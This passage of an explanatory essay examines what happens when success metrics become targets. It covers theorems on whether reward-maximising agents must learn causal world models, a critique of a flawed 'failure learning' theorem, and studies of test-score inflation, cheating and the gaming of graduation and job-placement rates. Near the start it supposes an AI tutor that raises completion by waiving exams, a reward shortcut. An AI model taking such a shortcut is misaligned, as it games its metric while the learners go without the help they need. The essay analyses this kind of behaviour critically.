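The theorem assumes domain dependence, meaning that the best policy changes when conditions change. Ceriscioli and Mohan use a stricter version, in which no single decision is best in every state that matters to the reward. Waiving an exam breaks this assumption if it beats every remedy, whatever the learner's problem. Ceriscioli and Mohan note that an agent can be perfectly robust without a causal model when one policy is optimal under all conditions. The theorem therefore does not cover the case in which the claim about success metrics is most plausible.

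Richens and Everitt make other assumptions. Their agent must cope with every local change to every variable in the environment, and it is told which change occurred. The model it must learn covers only variables that affect its reward, and if its regret is slightly above zero, it may miss weak causal links. They also assume that the agent's decision does not alter the environment, which fits a dropout predictor better than a tutor. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove that last assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

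A second group of theorems replaces changed conditions with varied goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can carry out many different sequences of up to n sub-goals, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. They prove that an observer can use its choices alone to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

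√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, if a hint leads a confused learner to give up 20 percent of the time, the estimate is within 6 percentage points of the true probability. If the hint does so 1 percent of the time, the error can be as large as 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. A very capable agent may therefore have no model of a rare route to failure.

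Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents mastered longer sequences.

Richens and colleagues also consider short-sighted agents, which are optimal only at goals they must reach with their next action. They prove that such an agent's behaviour does not usefully narrow down these probabilities, and conclude that the agent needs no world model. A tutor rewarded only for the learner's next answer comes close to this case, whereas one rewarded for a result at the end of a course has to plan across many steps.

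The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but no tutor sees everything a learner knows. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to agents that randomise, and requires competence at far fewer goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only good performance on average, and shows how much an agent loses by treating two different cases alike. Suppose two learners give the same wrong answer, but a fractions module has an 80 percent chance of helping one and a 20 percent chance of helping the other. If a system must bet on whether the module will help each learner, it wins 80 percent of its bets when it can tell them apart and only half when it treats them alike.

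That penalty exists only if the evaluation includes such pairs. If they make up 2 percent of the cases, confusing them lowers the average result by less than 1 percent. Nayebi therefore excludes evaluations in which one answer is almost always right. On a course that 95 percent of learners complete, a program that predicts completion for everyone is right 95 percent of the time without distinguishing between learners. Nayebi concludes more generally that, to perform well, an agent must make the distinctions its tasks test but need not make any others.

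*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out exactly, under idealised conditions, how much a system must know if it pursues a single reward, as a completion-maximising tutor would. In an environment with n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal gives n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that is not the same in every state. With 8 states and 4 actions, that is 16 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 224 separate probabilities, so the policy reflects only a small part of it.

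The result also assumes that nobody has prior grounds to favour one action over another. If everyone already knows that waiving exams maximises completion in every state, learning that the optimal policy waives them gives no information.

These theorems answer the claim for a system that must succeed with many kinds of learner, over long periods, on tests that distinguish between the learners' problems. They do not cover a system with one narrow reward and a shortcut to earning it, which is the kind that Sun and colleagues criticise.

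### A theorem in favour of studying failure

Sun and colleagues also argue in favour of records of failure, in what they call the Failure Learning Efficiency Theorem. It compares a program trained on n successful life histories with one trained on n records of failure. They measure each program by its "risk-avoidance utility" U, the expected resilience of the person it advises minus the expected damage when an outside shock hits one of that person's blind spots.

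They make three assumptions. Failures fall into a limited range of patterns, of effective dimension M. Successes vary much more, with effective dimension D_S. The database of failures covers its patterns well enough. The theorem then states that, with high probability,

U(failure) − U(success) ≥ c₁√(M log n / n) − c₂√(D_S log n / n) > 0

whenever M is less than D_S. Effective dimension here means roughly how many independent features a program must learn, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants whose values the paper does not give.

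The final "> 0" does not follow. If the constants are equal, the middle expression is c√(log n / n) × (√M − √D_S), which is negative exactly when M is less than D_S. With M = 5, D_S = 50, n = 1,000, natural logarithms and both constants set to 1, it is 0.186 − 0.588, or about −0.40. For it to be positive here, c₁/c₂ would have to exceed √10, or about 3.2. The required ratio grows as successes become more varied relative to failures, which is when the theorem is supposed to most favour learning from failure.

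With a lower bound of −0.40, the failure-trained program could be up to 0.40 worse, equal or much better, so the bound does not show which program is better.

The proof sketch implies the opposite sign. According to the sketch, learning something of dimension D to within an error ε takes at least about D/ε² examples, so the error after n examples shrinks roughly as √(D/n). The program with the smaller dimension should then have the smaller error, and subtracting its error from the other program's would give about +0.40. Reversing the terms would not complete the proof, because the sketch gives only a minimum number of examples for each program. Proving that the failure-trained program is ahead also requires showing that some modest number is enough for it. The sketch also doesn't explain how recognising patterns accurately makes the person who receives the advice more resilient.

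A corollary states that learning from failure needs fewer cases than learning from success, in the ratio M/D_S, or one tenth as many in the example. This ratio follows from the sketch's count of examples rather than the faulty inequality, but it assumes that failures are simpler than successes. Sun and colleagues support this assumption with recurring patterns in financial crises, ill health and obsolete careers, but they do not measure either dimension. The assumption may be false in schoolwork. An algebra exercise often has one right answer and many wrong ones, and a learner can reach the same wrong answer in several ways.

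### Records of those who left

The theorem also assumes a good database of failures, which Sun and colleagues themselves say institutions rarely keep. Without one, a system cannot learn why learners leave, however strong its incentives.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for programs that predict the results of their actions before choosing one. A prediction is calculated from the program's inputs, so a choice based on it cannot be better than the best choice those inputs allow. More parameters, longer reasoning or more simulated trials do not raise this limit. In the two-cause example, a program whose inputs are the same for both groups can get only 40 of the 100 at-risk learners through, however large the reward for getting 60 through. A short quiz that identifies the cause correctly for three quarters of each group would raise the limit to 50.

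Completion figures may not even show whether learners fail for different reasons. Suppose a college gives the module to a random half of its at-risk learners and evening classes to the rest, and 40 percent complete in each half. This result could come from a mixed group, in which each remedy suits half the learners, or from a uniform group, in which every learner has a 40 percent chance with either remedy. Matching remedies to causes would add 20 completions per hundred learners in the mixed group and none in the uniform one. More data of the same sort would not distinguish the two groups, but a fractions quiz and a question about working hours at enrolment could.

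In a related result, Nayebi proves that even when an agent's behaviour reveals the exact probability of every result of every action, it does not, in general, reveal what would have happened to the same individual under a different action. People who ask why a learner left often want to know this. Richens and Everitt make the corresponding point about training, that an incentive to learn a causal model does not help if the data are compatible with several different models.

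Asking leavers why they left helps only if those who reply are representative. Suppose 100 learners left last year, 40 because they lacked a prerequisite and 60 because they lacked time. Of the 40, 30 answer a survey, but only 15 of the 60 do because they are busier. Two thirds of respondents then cite the prerequisite, although most leavers lacked time. This is a selection effect, a misleading result that arises because the people measured are not a fair sample of those concerned. Suppose this year's 100 at-risk learners have the same mix of problems and the college can afford only one remedy for all of them. Based on the survey, it would choose the prerequisite module, which would get 36 learners through, instead of evening classes, which would get 44 through. Surveying ten times as many leavers with the same response rates would make the college more confident in the wrong choice.

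A college could correct the figures if it knew the response rate for each cause of failure, but to calculate those rates it would need to know why the learners who did not reply had failed. The theorems about robust agents are of little help here, because Richens and Everitt list selection bias among the changes that their framework does not naturally represent.

Ordinary testing may not expose the gap either. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026), a survey of how distortions enter AI systems, lists missing or incomplete data among the technical sources of bias. Maghool and Ceravolo note that conventional evaluation compares a model with labelled data and assumes that the labels are true, even when the data omit some of the cases the system will be used on. If the same leavers are missing from both the training and test data, a model can score well without being tested on them.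 Maghool and Ceravolo add that overall accuracy can hide large differences between subgroups, and that analysts see only differences between the subgroups they choose to compare. A college that breaks its results down by age and sex, but not by reason for leaving, will not discover that its model fails for learners who lack time.

Better incentives would give a college a reason to start collecting the missing information about why learners fail. It would still have to trace people who have left, persuade them to talk, and try different remedies on enough learners to find out which one works for whom. A program trained on the college's existing records can't do any of this unless someone gives it a way to collect new information.

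## What happened when schools were judged by test scores?

By the 1990s, states such as Kentucky and Texas were rewarding and penalising schools for their pupils' test scores. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 extended the practice to the whole United States and judged each school largely by the percentage of its pupils who reached a pass mark called "proficient". The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 replaced it and gave states more choice over what to measure.

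A low test score, like a low completion rate, does not show what caused it. Ho and Polikoff (2025) point out in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* that tests alone cannot distinguish low scores caused by a lack of effort from those caused by a lack of support. Governments can therefore use the results to demand more of schools, and schools can use them to demand more help, though governments usually have more power to enforce their demands.

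### Checking one test against another

Scores are inflated when they rise further than pupils' knowledge of the subject. This can happen because a test covers only part of the subject, and teachers may learn to predict which part. Suppose a mathematics syllabus has ten topics, the state test covers the same four every year, and pupils get half the questions right on every topic. Teachers then move lesson time from the six untested topics to the four tested ones, until pupils get 80 percent right on the four and 30 percent on the six. The test score rises from 50 to 80 percent, but the average across all ten topics is still 50 percent.

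Daniel Koretz, an American testing researcher, calls this reallocation. It is the earlier problem of two tasks and one bonus, except that here the tasks are topics. He distinguishes it from coaching, which is practice in features of the test unrelated to the subject, such as crossing out obviously wrong answers in a multiple-choice question. *Limitations in the Use of Achievement Tests as Measures of Educators' Productivity* (Koretz, 2002) concluded that simple forms of test-based accountability can seriously inflate scores.

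To detect inflation, researchers compare gains on the state's test with gains on an audit test, a second test of the same subject that carries no rewards or penalties. The usual audit test in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Only a sample of pupils takes it, each pupil answers only some of the questions, and no school receives a score, so teachers have little reason to prepare for it. Researchers express the gains on both tests in standard deviations to make them comparable. For scale, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) cites a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations in third-grade reading between small and large classes in Tennessee.

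In Kentucky, an early case, state test scores rose in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, according to White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether such gains were real. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state's test but not at all on NAEP. Mathematics gains were roughly four times as large on the state's test as on NAEP.

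*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) surveyed Kentucky's teachers, who credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. Education Week (1998) obtained a draft review of the test in which the reviewers said they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the system changed.

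Texas had gains so large that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein and colleagues compared these gains with NAEP results and found a similar gap. The table adds figures for New York and for 26 states from Ho and Polikoff's review, and recent national figures from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026).

| Pupils and period | Gain on state test (standard deviations) | Gain on NAEP (standard deviations) |
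|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, fourth-grade reading, 1992–94 | about 0.75 | none |
| Texas, fourth-grade reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49, depending on ethnic group | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| New York, eighth-grade mathematics, 2005–09 | more than 0.5 | less than 0.1 |
| 26 states, average over two years, 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| States with comparable tests, average over two years, 2009–24 | 0.05 | about 0 |

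A gap between the two tests does not prove score inflation. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argued against the Texas study that scores naturally rise more on a test built around the state's own curriculum than on a more general one. Pupils may also start trying harder on the state's test, or weak pupils may miss it but still sit NAEP. But Texas reused much the same format and content every year, which is when reallocation and coaching work best.

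Chance explains some small gaps but not the large ones. Reardon and colleagues estimate that NAEP's measure of a state's two-year change is typically off by about 0.045 standard deviations. A gap of 0.05 in one state therefore means little, but the gaps in Kentucky and New York are many times larger. The recent national gap is small, yet it appeared in every two-year period they studied. They estimate that changes on the two tests have a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83, so states that improved more on their own tests usually improved more on NAEP too. They do not try to work out how much of the gap comes from better alignment with the curriculum and how much from score inflation.

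Brian Jacob's 2005 study of Chicago came closer to separating the two by looking at individual questions. In 1996 the city began putting low-scoring schools on probation and making low-scoring pupils repeat a grade. Mathematics and reading scores then rose sharply relative to both the city's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state exam. Jacob concluded from the pattern of answers that pupils had gained skills specific to the city's test and were trying harder. Teachers also shifted time away from science and social studies.

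### Pupils near the pass mark

A pass mark affects which pupils get attention as well as which topics. Suppose the mark is 60 and a pupil's score varies around their true level with a standard deviation of 5 points. A pupil at level 58 has a 34 percent chance of passing, and extra teaching worth 3 points raises that to 58 percent. A pupil at level 30 has almost no chance, and improving by 15 points raises it to only about 1 in 740. The second pupil has learned five times as much but adds 0.001 to the school's expected number of passes, compared with 0.23 for the first.

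Finding out why a pupil fails can therefore do nothing for a school's rating, even when it leads to a remedy that works. The pupil at 30 may never have grasped place value, or may need glasses. Finding out which could raise that pupil's score by 15 points but would add almost nothing to the school's pass rate that year. The same effort spent on the pupil at 58 could raise the pass rate immediately. No Child Left Behind aimed for every pupil to be proficient by 2014, which gave schools a long-term reason to help the weakest, but each year's rating depended on that year's passes.

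In 2005, the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings described a Texas elementary school where teachers sorted pupils into those sure to pass, those who might pass with help and those they considered hopeless. The middle group, known as "bubble kids", got the extra help. Ho and Polikoff report some evidence that the practice was widespread, but consider its effect on achievement unclear.

In a 2010 study, Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for that effect in Chicago. They compared fifth-graders' scores before and after two reforms, the city's in 1996 and No Child Left Behind. Both times, pupils in the middle of the range made noteworthy gains in reading and mathematics, while the weakest pupils scored no higher than before. Results for the strongest pupils were mixed. Ho and Polikoff note that other researchers have looked for gains concentrated near the pass mark and not found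 them.

A state can reduce the problem by rewarding progress below the pass mark. In 2009–10, Delaware divided the scores below "proficient" into four levels. A school earned 150 points for a pupil who climbed from the lowest level to the next, and 300 for any pupil who finished the year proficient. According to Ho and Polikoff, almost every state now includes some measure of growth in its school ratings, but the percentage of proficient pupils still has a major role.

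### Cheating and exclusion

Changing a pupil's answer sheet can raise the score without the pupil learning anything. Jacob and Levitt searched Chicago's records for classes whose scores jumped in one year and fell back in the next, and whose pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. Small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated. A later cheating scandal in Atlanta ended with racketeering convictions for 11 teachers.

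Schools can also legally raise their average score by excluding low-scoring pupils. In Chicago, Jacob found that schools placed more pupils in special education after the city attached greater consequences to test scores. Texas exempted some special-education pupils from its test, so reclassifying a weak pupil could improve a school's results.

The obvious defence against selective testing is to test everyone. Koretz (1997) reports in *The Assessment of Students With Disabilities in Kentucky* that the state included nearly all pupils with disabilities, except those with the most serious ones. But a disproportionate number of the fourth-graders with disabilities scored zero in mathematics or did not attempt the questions. Schools could no longer raise their averages by leaving these pupils out, but a zero did not show teachers what the pupils could or could not do. Many states now enter a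 zero for any pupil who misses the test. This removes the schools' incentive to keep pupils away, but these zeros don't show what the pupils can do either.

Excluding pupils can affect an audit test too. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but the gain was in doubt because some pupils had been left out of the 1998 test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. Kentucky's fourth-graders had therefore improved in reading, though later than the state's test had suggested.

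### Real gains under pressure

The best evidence that accountability helped also comes from NAEP. Only some states had accountability systems before No Child Left Behind, so Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) compared how NAEP scores changed in those states and in the others once the law applied to all of them. They estimated that the law raised elementary mathematics scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly the effect of smaller classes in Tennessee, but found no comparable gain in reading. Schools had little reason to coach pupils for NAEP, so score inflation is unlikely to explain the mathematics gain.

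Another study, hosted by Columbia Business School, used differences between states' rules. A school on the borderline in its own state would have been almost certain to pass, or to fail, in some others. Comparing schools this way, the study found that pressure had neutral or positive effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning and on their gains in low-stakes tests of reading, mathematics and science. Teachers felt less secure in their jobs, and untenured teachers in the tested grades worked longer hours.

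Not every programme worked. Comparisons of schools just above and below a rating cut-off found benefits in North Carolina, Wisconsin and Kentucky, roughly none in Louisiana and Michigan, and none or slight harm in New York State. In 2011 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, judged that the effects on low-stakes tests were usually small and often close to zero. Ho and Polikoff are more positive, partly because newer studies with better methods found larger gains and partly because they do not regard an effect of 0.2 standard deviations as small. But they agree that accountability has done little to narrow the gaps between groups of pupils.

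Pressure to raise scores also made school districts want to know which topics their pupils had not learned. State results usually arrive too late to help teachers plan lessons, so districts bought or built their own tests to give during the year. Ho and Polikoff describe these tests as very widely used, especially in cities. Their use suggests that a system judged on success can still have a reason to examine failure. However, teachers could also use the tests to see which pupils were close to the pass mark.

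Few researchers have followed pupils long enough to see whether gains lasted. David Deming and colleagues (2016) did so for pupils who attended Texas high schools in the 1990s. Schools close to being labelled "Low Performing" raised their scores on the state's test, and their pupils were more likely to enrol in college and finish it, and earned more at age 25. In higher-performing schools, accountability left pupils worse off, which Deming and colleagues attribute to schools moving low-scoring pupils into categories exempt from the test.

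Test scores can also be a good guide to teaching quality. A teacher's value-added is the average amount by which pupils' scores exceed what their earlier scores and other information would predict. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014) linked the school records of about 2.5 million children to tax data. They found that pupils with high value-added teachers were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. Having a teacher one standard deviation higher in value-added for a single year raised earnings at age 28 by about 1.3 percent.

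That finding mostly concerns value-added scores from before teachers' careers depended on them. After 2009 the federal government pushed states to include such measures in teacher evaluations, and a national study that Ho and Polikoff cite found that the reforms had no effect on pupils' achievement. Goodhart's law may not be the reason. In 24 state systems, fewer than 5 percent of teachers were rated as needing improvement, so most had little to fear from the measure. Value-added estimates have closely matched the results of experiments that randomly assigned pupils to teachers, but Ho and Polikoff would like more evidence on whether this holds when the stakes are high.

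### Attempts to build a better target

The simplest fix is to lower the stakes or spread them over several measures. But early research found that states that published school results without attaching consequences did not get the improvements seen in states that attached them. Other proposals keep the stakes and change the test.

Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed in 2010 to build the audit into the test. Some questions would cover parts of the syllabus that the test normally neglects, to expose reallocation. Others would cover familiar material in an unfamiliar form, to expose coaching. If a school's pupils did well on the usual questions and badly on these, its gains would be suspect. This would provide a check on single schools, which NAEP does not, without the wait for NAEP results. When Koretz and colleagues assessed the idea in 2016, they found it promising in theory but hard to carry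 out. Tests have little room for extra questions, and some topics may be missing because they are expensive to test.

Derek Neal proposes using two tests. One would stay stable to track progress over the years and would have no direct consequences for teachers or schools. The other would determine rewards, and its content and format would change so much each year that teachers could prepare for it only by teaching the whole syllabus.

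Such a test needs a scoring method that doesn't depend on comparing difficulty from year to year. Gadi Barlevy and Neal proposed one, called pay for percentile, in 2012. It compares each pupil only with pupils elsewhere who had the same score a year earlier. If a pupil who started at 30 now beats 80 percent of the others who started at 30, the teacher gets a score of 80 for that pupil, and the bonus depends on the class average. A pupil who started at 58 can earn the teacher just as much, so there is no pass mark for teachers to concentrate help around. The method uses only ranks, so the questions can be new every year. It does not prevent cheating or reward work on anything the test cannot measure.

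Koretz wrote in 2020 that such redesigns, including pay for percentile and built-in audit questions, "have not affected practice" (quoted in the Nonpartisan Education Review). Pay for percentile has been tested in field trials, however. In a randomised experiment covering 216 schools in western China, Prashant Loyalka and colleagues found that it raised achievement more than bonuses based on class averages or average gains, and that pupils across the ability range benefited. In Tanzania, Isaac Mbiti and colleagues found that a simpler scheme with several pass marks at different levels worked at least as well, perhaps because teachers could see what they had to achieve.

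In rural Uganda, officials criticise schools whose pupils do badly in the primary leaving exam, and some teachers encourage weak pupils to drop out before they reach it. Daniel Gilligan and colleagues ran a trial there that offered sixth-grade mathematics teachers a bonus under a scheme called pay for percentile. They measured whether pupils stayed in school as well as what they scored. Average scores did not improve, but two school years later 60 percent of the pupils were still attending, compared with 56 percent in schools without the bonus. Among schools that had mathematics textbooks, attendance was 64 percent with the bonus and 57 percent without it, and the bonus also improved pupils' scores on questions that the books covered.

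## What happened when completion, graduation and job placement became targets?

Institutions have more direct ways to improve graduation, completion and placement rates than test scores. Schools don't write the state tests, but they do decide who passes their courses. Colleges award their own grades, and staff at a job-training centre may choose the day they record a client as having left. How far institutions used these methods, and how much of the improvement was real, varied by metric.

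### High-school graduation

No Child Left Behind required states to judge high schools partly by their graduation rates, and from 2010 the federal government pressed states to set higher goals. Between 2000 and 2016, the national graduation rate calculated from schools' own figures rose by 18 percentage points. *Is the Rise of High School Graduation Rates Real?* (Harris, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tries to separate real gains in education from what it calls strategic behaviour.

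One reason for doubt is that a household survey, which schools cannot influence, shows a rise of only about 10 points over the same years. Part of the gap may be harmless, because the survey counts people aged 18 to 24 who hold either a diploma or a GED, a certificate for passing an equivalency exam, while the schools' rate counts only regular diplomas. A pupil who earns a diploma instead of a GED therefore raises the schools' rate but not the survey's.

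Local scandals gave more reason for doubt. In Washington, D.C., teachers sent pupils home with homework packets and counted these as completed courses. State investigators in Prince George's County, Maryland, found improper grade changes and graduates who had missed more school than the law allowed. San Diego and other California districts counted people with adult-education qualifications as graduates and wrongly omitted some school leavers from the calculation.

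Harris and colleagues first compared 4,557 school districts before and after the law to find out whether such cases were typical. Districts that started below their state's graduation goal improved more than those that started above it, so the pressure probably did raise graduation rates. The researchers concede that none of their analyses on this point is persuasive alone.

Graduation rates rose slightly faster in the four states that required pupils to pass a state exam to graduate throughout 2000–2017 than in the 18 that never did. If schools had raised graduation rates mainly by lowering standards, rates should have risen less in the states with an exam. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers so few states and pupils usually sat the exam a year or two before the end of school, which left schools time to relax standards afterwards.

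States could also drop the exam, and seven that had one in 2000 had none in 2017. Nevada replaced its exam with new ones that, for two years, pupils had to take but not pass. It also offered diplomas to people who had failed the old exam as far back as 1980. Chester Finn, who describes the change in Education Next's *Rising Graduation Rates Signal Risk of Sinking Standards* (2019), argues that higher standards have no constituency because pupils, parents, teachers and politicians all welcome more diplomas. Like waiving the exam in the earlier hypothetical example, Nevada's change helps a pupil graduate whether the obstacle was weak algebra or a night job.

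Harris and colleagues also argue that pupils moved from GEDs to more demanding diplomas, citing a rise from 5.8 diplomas per GED in 2000 to 7.1 in 2008. Their yearly figures support this less well, because the ratio jumped to 8.8 in 2002, before the law had much effect, and then gradually fell as the number of GEDs rose from 329,000 to 467,000.

The most detailed evidence comes from Louisiana, where graduation's share of a high school's official score rose from a tenth to about half in the years up to 2013. Schools could offer credit recovery, which lets pupils make up a course they have failed, often online and sometimes just by passing a test. In schools under threat of sanctions, the share of older pupils who took such a course rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. About half of the state's pupils attended those schools, so on this estimate credit recovery explains at most 2 to 2.5 points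 of a 9-point rise in the graduation rate. The estimate is rough because the state's transcripts did not label the courses, so the researchers inferred them from pupils who took more than one mathematics course in a year. They also could not measure whether teachers had made ordinary courses easier to pass.

Louisiana schools also gave every pupil who left one of dozens of exit codes, which distinguish, for example, a transfer to a private school from expulsion or dropping out. The codes mostly record where a pupil went, so "dropout" covers both a pupil who could not follow the lessons and one who had to earn money.

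Accountability affected even this limited record. A pupil coded as moving to another state, a private school or home schooling no longer counts against the school, and the state finds these moves hard to check. The share of exits coded this way rose by about 2 percentage points between 2005 and 2014, and an audit could not confirm large numbers of them. Some education leaders told the researchers they feared that schools were having families of dropouts fill in the home-schooling form. But fewer leavers had no code, perhaps because schools under pressure kept better records.

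Harris and colleagues attribute the changes at Louisiana schools that were not under threat to real gains, strategic behaviour and better data, in roughly equal parts. They are more confident in the national figures, because a false transfer distorts one school's rate much more than the national rate, and they conclude that a substantial share of the national rise was real. Harris still sees a general problem with accountability systems, which "put pressure on schools to increase the metrics" (quoted in Tulane University, 2026).

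### College completion and easier grades

American colleges saw a similar rise. The six-year graduation rate went from 52.0 percent for students who entered in 1991 to 59.7 percent for those who entered in 2010. *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (Denning, Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes this as puzzling, because most of the known trends among students and colleges suggested that graduation rates would fall. More young people were enrolling, including weaker students. Students were studying less and paying more, and colleges were spending slightly less on teaching per student.

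To measure how much each factor mattered, they used two national surveys that followed the high-school classes of 1992 and 2004. Completion within eight years rose from 48.7 percent for the earlier class to 52.5 percent for the later one, a gain of 3.8 points. They fitted a formula that uses mathematics scores, family background, type of college and the number of students per teacher to predict a student's chance of graduating. Then they gave the later students the characteristics of earlier students with the same rank and recalculated the predictions. The changes in these characteristics should have lowered completion by 1.9 points, so a rise of 5.7 points remained unexplained.

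Adding first-year college grades changed the result, because the rise in the average grade from 2.44 to 2.65 on a four-point scale alone accounted for 3.6 of the 3.8 points. Grades directly affect completion because many colleges dismiss students whose average stays below about 2.0. But higher grades could also mean that students had learned more, and the calculation cannot show whether they had.

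Denning and colleagues therefore looked for students who had learned the same amount but received different grades. At nine large public universities, first-year grades rose by 0.019 points a year during the 1990s. They still rose by 0.014 points a year among students with the same admission-test scores, major, first-term courses and home postal district.

Better evidence comes from a public liberal arts college that reused final exams in two required science courses. Among students with the same score on the same exam, course grades rose by 0.06 points with each later year of entry, which would add up to more than half a grade over ten years. Across all first-year courses, the yearly rise after allowing for exam scores was only about a third as large, and the data come from one college. Still, better learning can't easily explain the result unless students had improved in parts of the course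 that the final exam did not test.

Easier grading is a shortcut because it lifts a student over the 2.0 line without addressing the cause of the low marks, whether that was poor preparation or long hours at work. It does little for a student who runs out of money. The surveys contain students' grades and backgrounds, but the analysis doesn't measure why students left, and a college that eases its grading has less need to find out why its students leave.

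It is less certain whether the pressure to raise completion caused the easier grading. Denning and colleagues consider it a likely cause, partly because completion rose most at public colleges, where states had tied more funding to completion. But grades also rose at private non-profit colleges, and teachers have their own reasons to grade generously, since students give better evaluations to teachers who give them high grades. The extra graduates were not necessarily worse off, even if their degrees reflected less learning than before.

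### Paying colleges for results

Under performance-based funding, a state pays public colleges partly for the students they retain or graduate. More states adopted it from the 1990s onwards. Denning and colleagues say there is mixed evidence on whether it produces more degrees, and point out that the money can only work if it leads colleges to change something.

In 2015, Nicholas Hillman and colleagues found little improvement in retention or two-year degrees under Washington State's performance-funding scheme for community colleges, but the colleges awarded more short certificates. These certificates may be useful to students, but they are also the quickest way for a college to increase its count of awards. In 2017, Mark Umbricht and colleagues found that Indiana's public universities admitted a smaller share of applicants after the state introduced performance funding, but did not produce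 more graduates.

Justin Ortagus and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2020 and found the same pattern. Effects on retention and graduation were mostly small or absent, but there was good evidence of side effects, including more selective admissions and more short certificates. Some states now pay extra for graduates from low-income or minority backgrounds, which weakens the incentive to turn such applicants away. However, a student's income or race does not show why that student might leave, and neither does the risk score from the prediction software that many colleges use.

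### Job placement in federal training

Job training offers the best test of a placement target, because researchers could check the official results against an experiment. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 set up more than 600 local centres to train poor and unemployed Americans. Its stated aim was to increase their earnings and reduce their dependence on welfare. The Department of Labor judged each centre by the share of clients who had a job when they left the programme and by their wages. It adjusted the targets for local unemployment and the kinds of people each centre served.

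A successful centre could earn a reward worth as much as 20 to 30 percent of its regular budget, which staff could not take as pay. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) shows that such a reward can distort decisions even when staff care only about clients' lifetime earnings. A centre may give this year's places to people it can put into jobs quickly, because the reward will pay for more training next year.

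The department wanted to know how much training added to earnings, which requires an estimate of what clients would have earned without it. An experiment to estimate this at just 16 centres took seven years and cost over $21 million (Courty and Marschke, 2003, *Making Government Accountable*). Phoning clients on the day they left was much cheaper and gave managers an answer at once.

#### Whom to enrol

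Critics expected centres to cream-skim, or enrol people who would find work easily even without help. In Tennessee, 70.7 percent of participants found jobs. Kathryn Anderson and colleagues estimated that the figure would have been 61.6 percent if eligible people had enrolled at random. But staff selection did not cause the whole gap, because many eligible people never applied. Some already had steady jobs, and others had not heard of the programme.

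A study of four centres, which looked at each stage separately, found that accepted applicants who were black, poorer, less educated or without recent work were less likely to end up enrolled. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers instead favoured applicants with low expected earnings. Heckman and colleagues take this to mean that the staff's wish to help the neediest outweighed the incentive.

Courty, Kim and Marschke found in *Curbing Creamskimming* that when the rewards changed, caseworkers enrolled more people from the groups that had become more valuable to the centre's score. Caseworkers could still choose the most promising applicants within each group.

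Cream-skimming affected total earnings less than critics had feared. Assuming that training does not change how people rank by earnings, Heckman and colleagues calculated that women between the 20th and 90th percentiles all gained about the same amount, so choosing the stronger candidates among them did not waste money or save much. Women in the bottom fifth had no earnings over 18 months with or without the programme. A centre with a placement target had a strong reason to avoid these women, even though finding out what kept them from working might have shown that they needed a different kind of help.

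#### When to count

Under an earlier federal programme, centres had avoided recording failures by keeping clients listed as enrolled, sometimes for two or three years after the last contact. JTPA therefore required centres to record an exit within 90 days of a client's last service. Courty and Marschke found that, on average, centres recorded the exit on the last day of training if the client had a job that day. Otherwise, they waited until the client found work or the 90 days ran out. Had they recorded everyone at the end of training, their employment rates would have been 20 percent lower.

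What centres did at the end of the financial year suggests that they delayed recording some leavers to meet their targets, and not simply to give staff time to help people find jobs. Suppose a centre needs 64 percent of its leavers in work. It has recorded 95 leavers, 62 of them with jobs, and 10 more people have finished training without finding one. Recording those 10 would lower its rate from 65 percent to 59 percent, so the centre has reason to hold them over until next year. If only 50 of the 95 had jobs, the centre would miss its target either way and would do better to record all 10 at once, so that they didn't lower next year's rate. Centres behaved in roughly this way. Those that did so most also had the smallest earnings gains per client, which Courty and Marschke attribute to staff spending time on this that could have gone into training.

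In 1990 the department began to replace these measures with ones based on whether clients had worked, and what they had earned, in the 13 weeks after leaving. It also dropped a measure of cost per placement, which had discouraged longer courses. Courty and Marschke surveyed the centres that had taken part in the experiment, and nine of the eleven that answered the relevant questions said they kept track of clients until the 13 weeks were up. One called each client in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Some paid for childcare, transport or work clothes, and some pressed employers to keep clients on, but the centres stopped all of these efforts after week 13.

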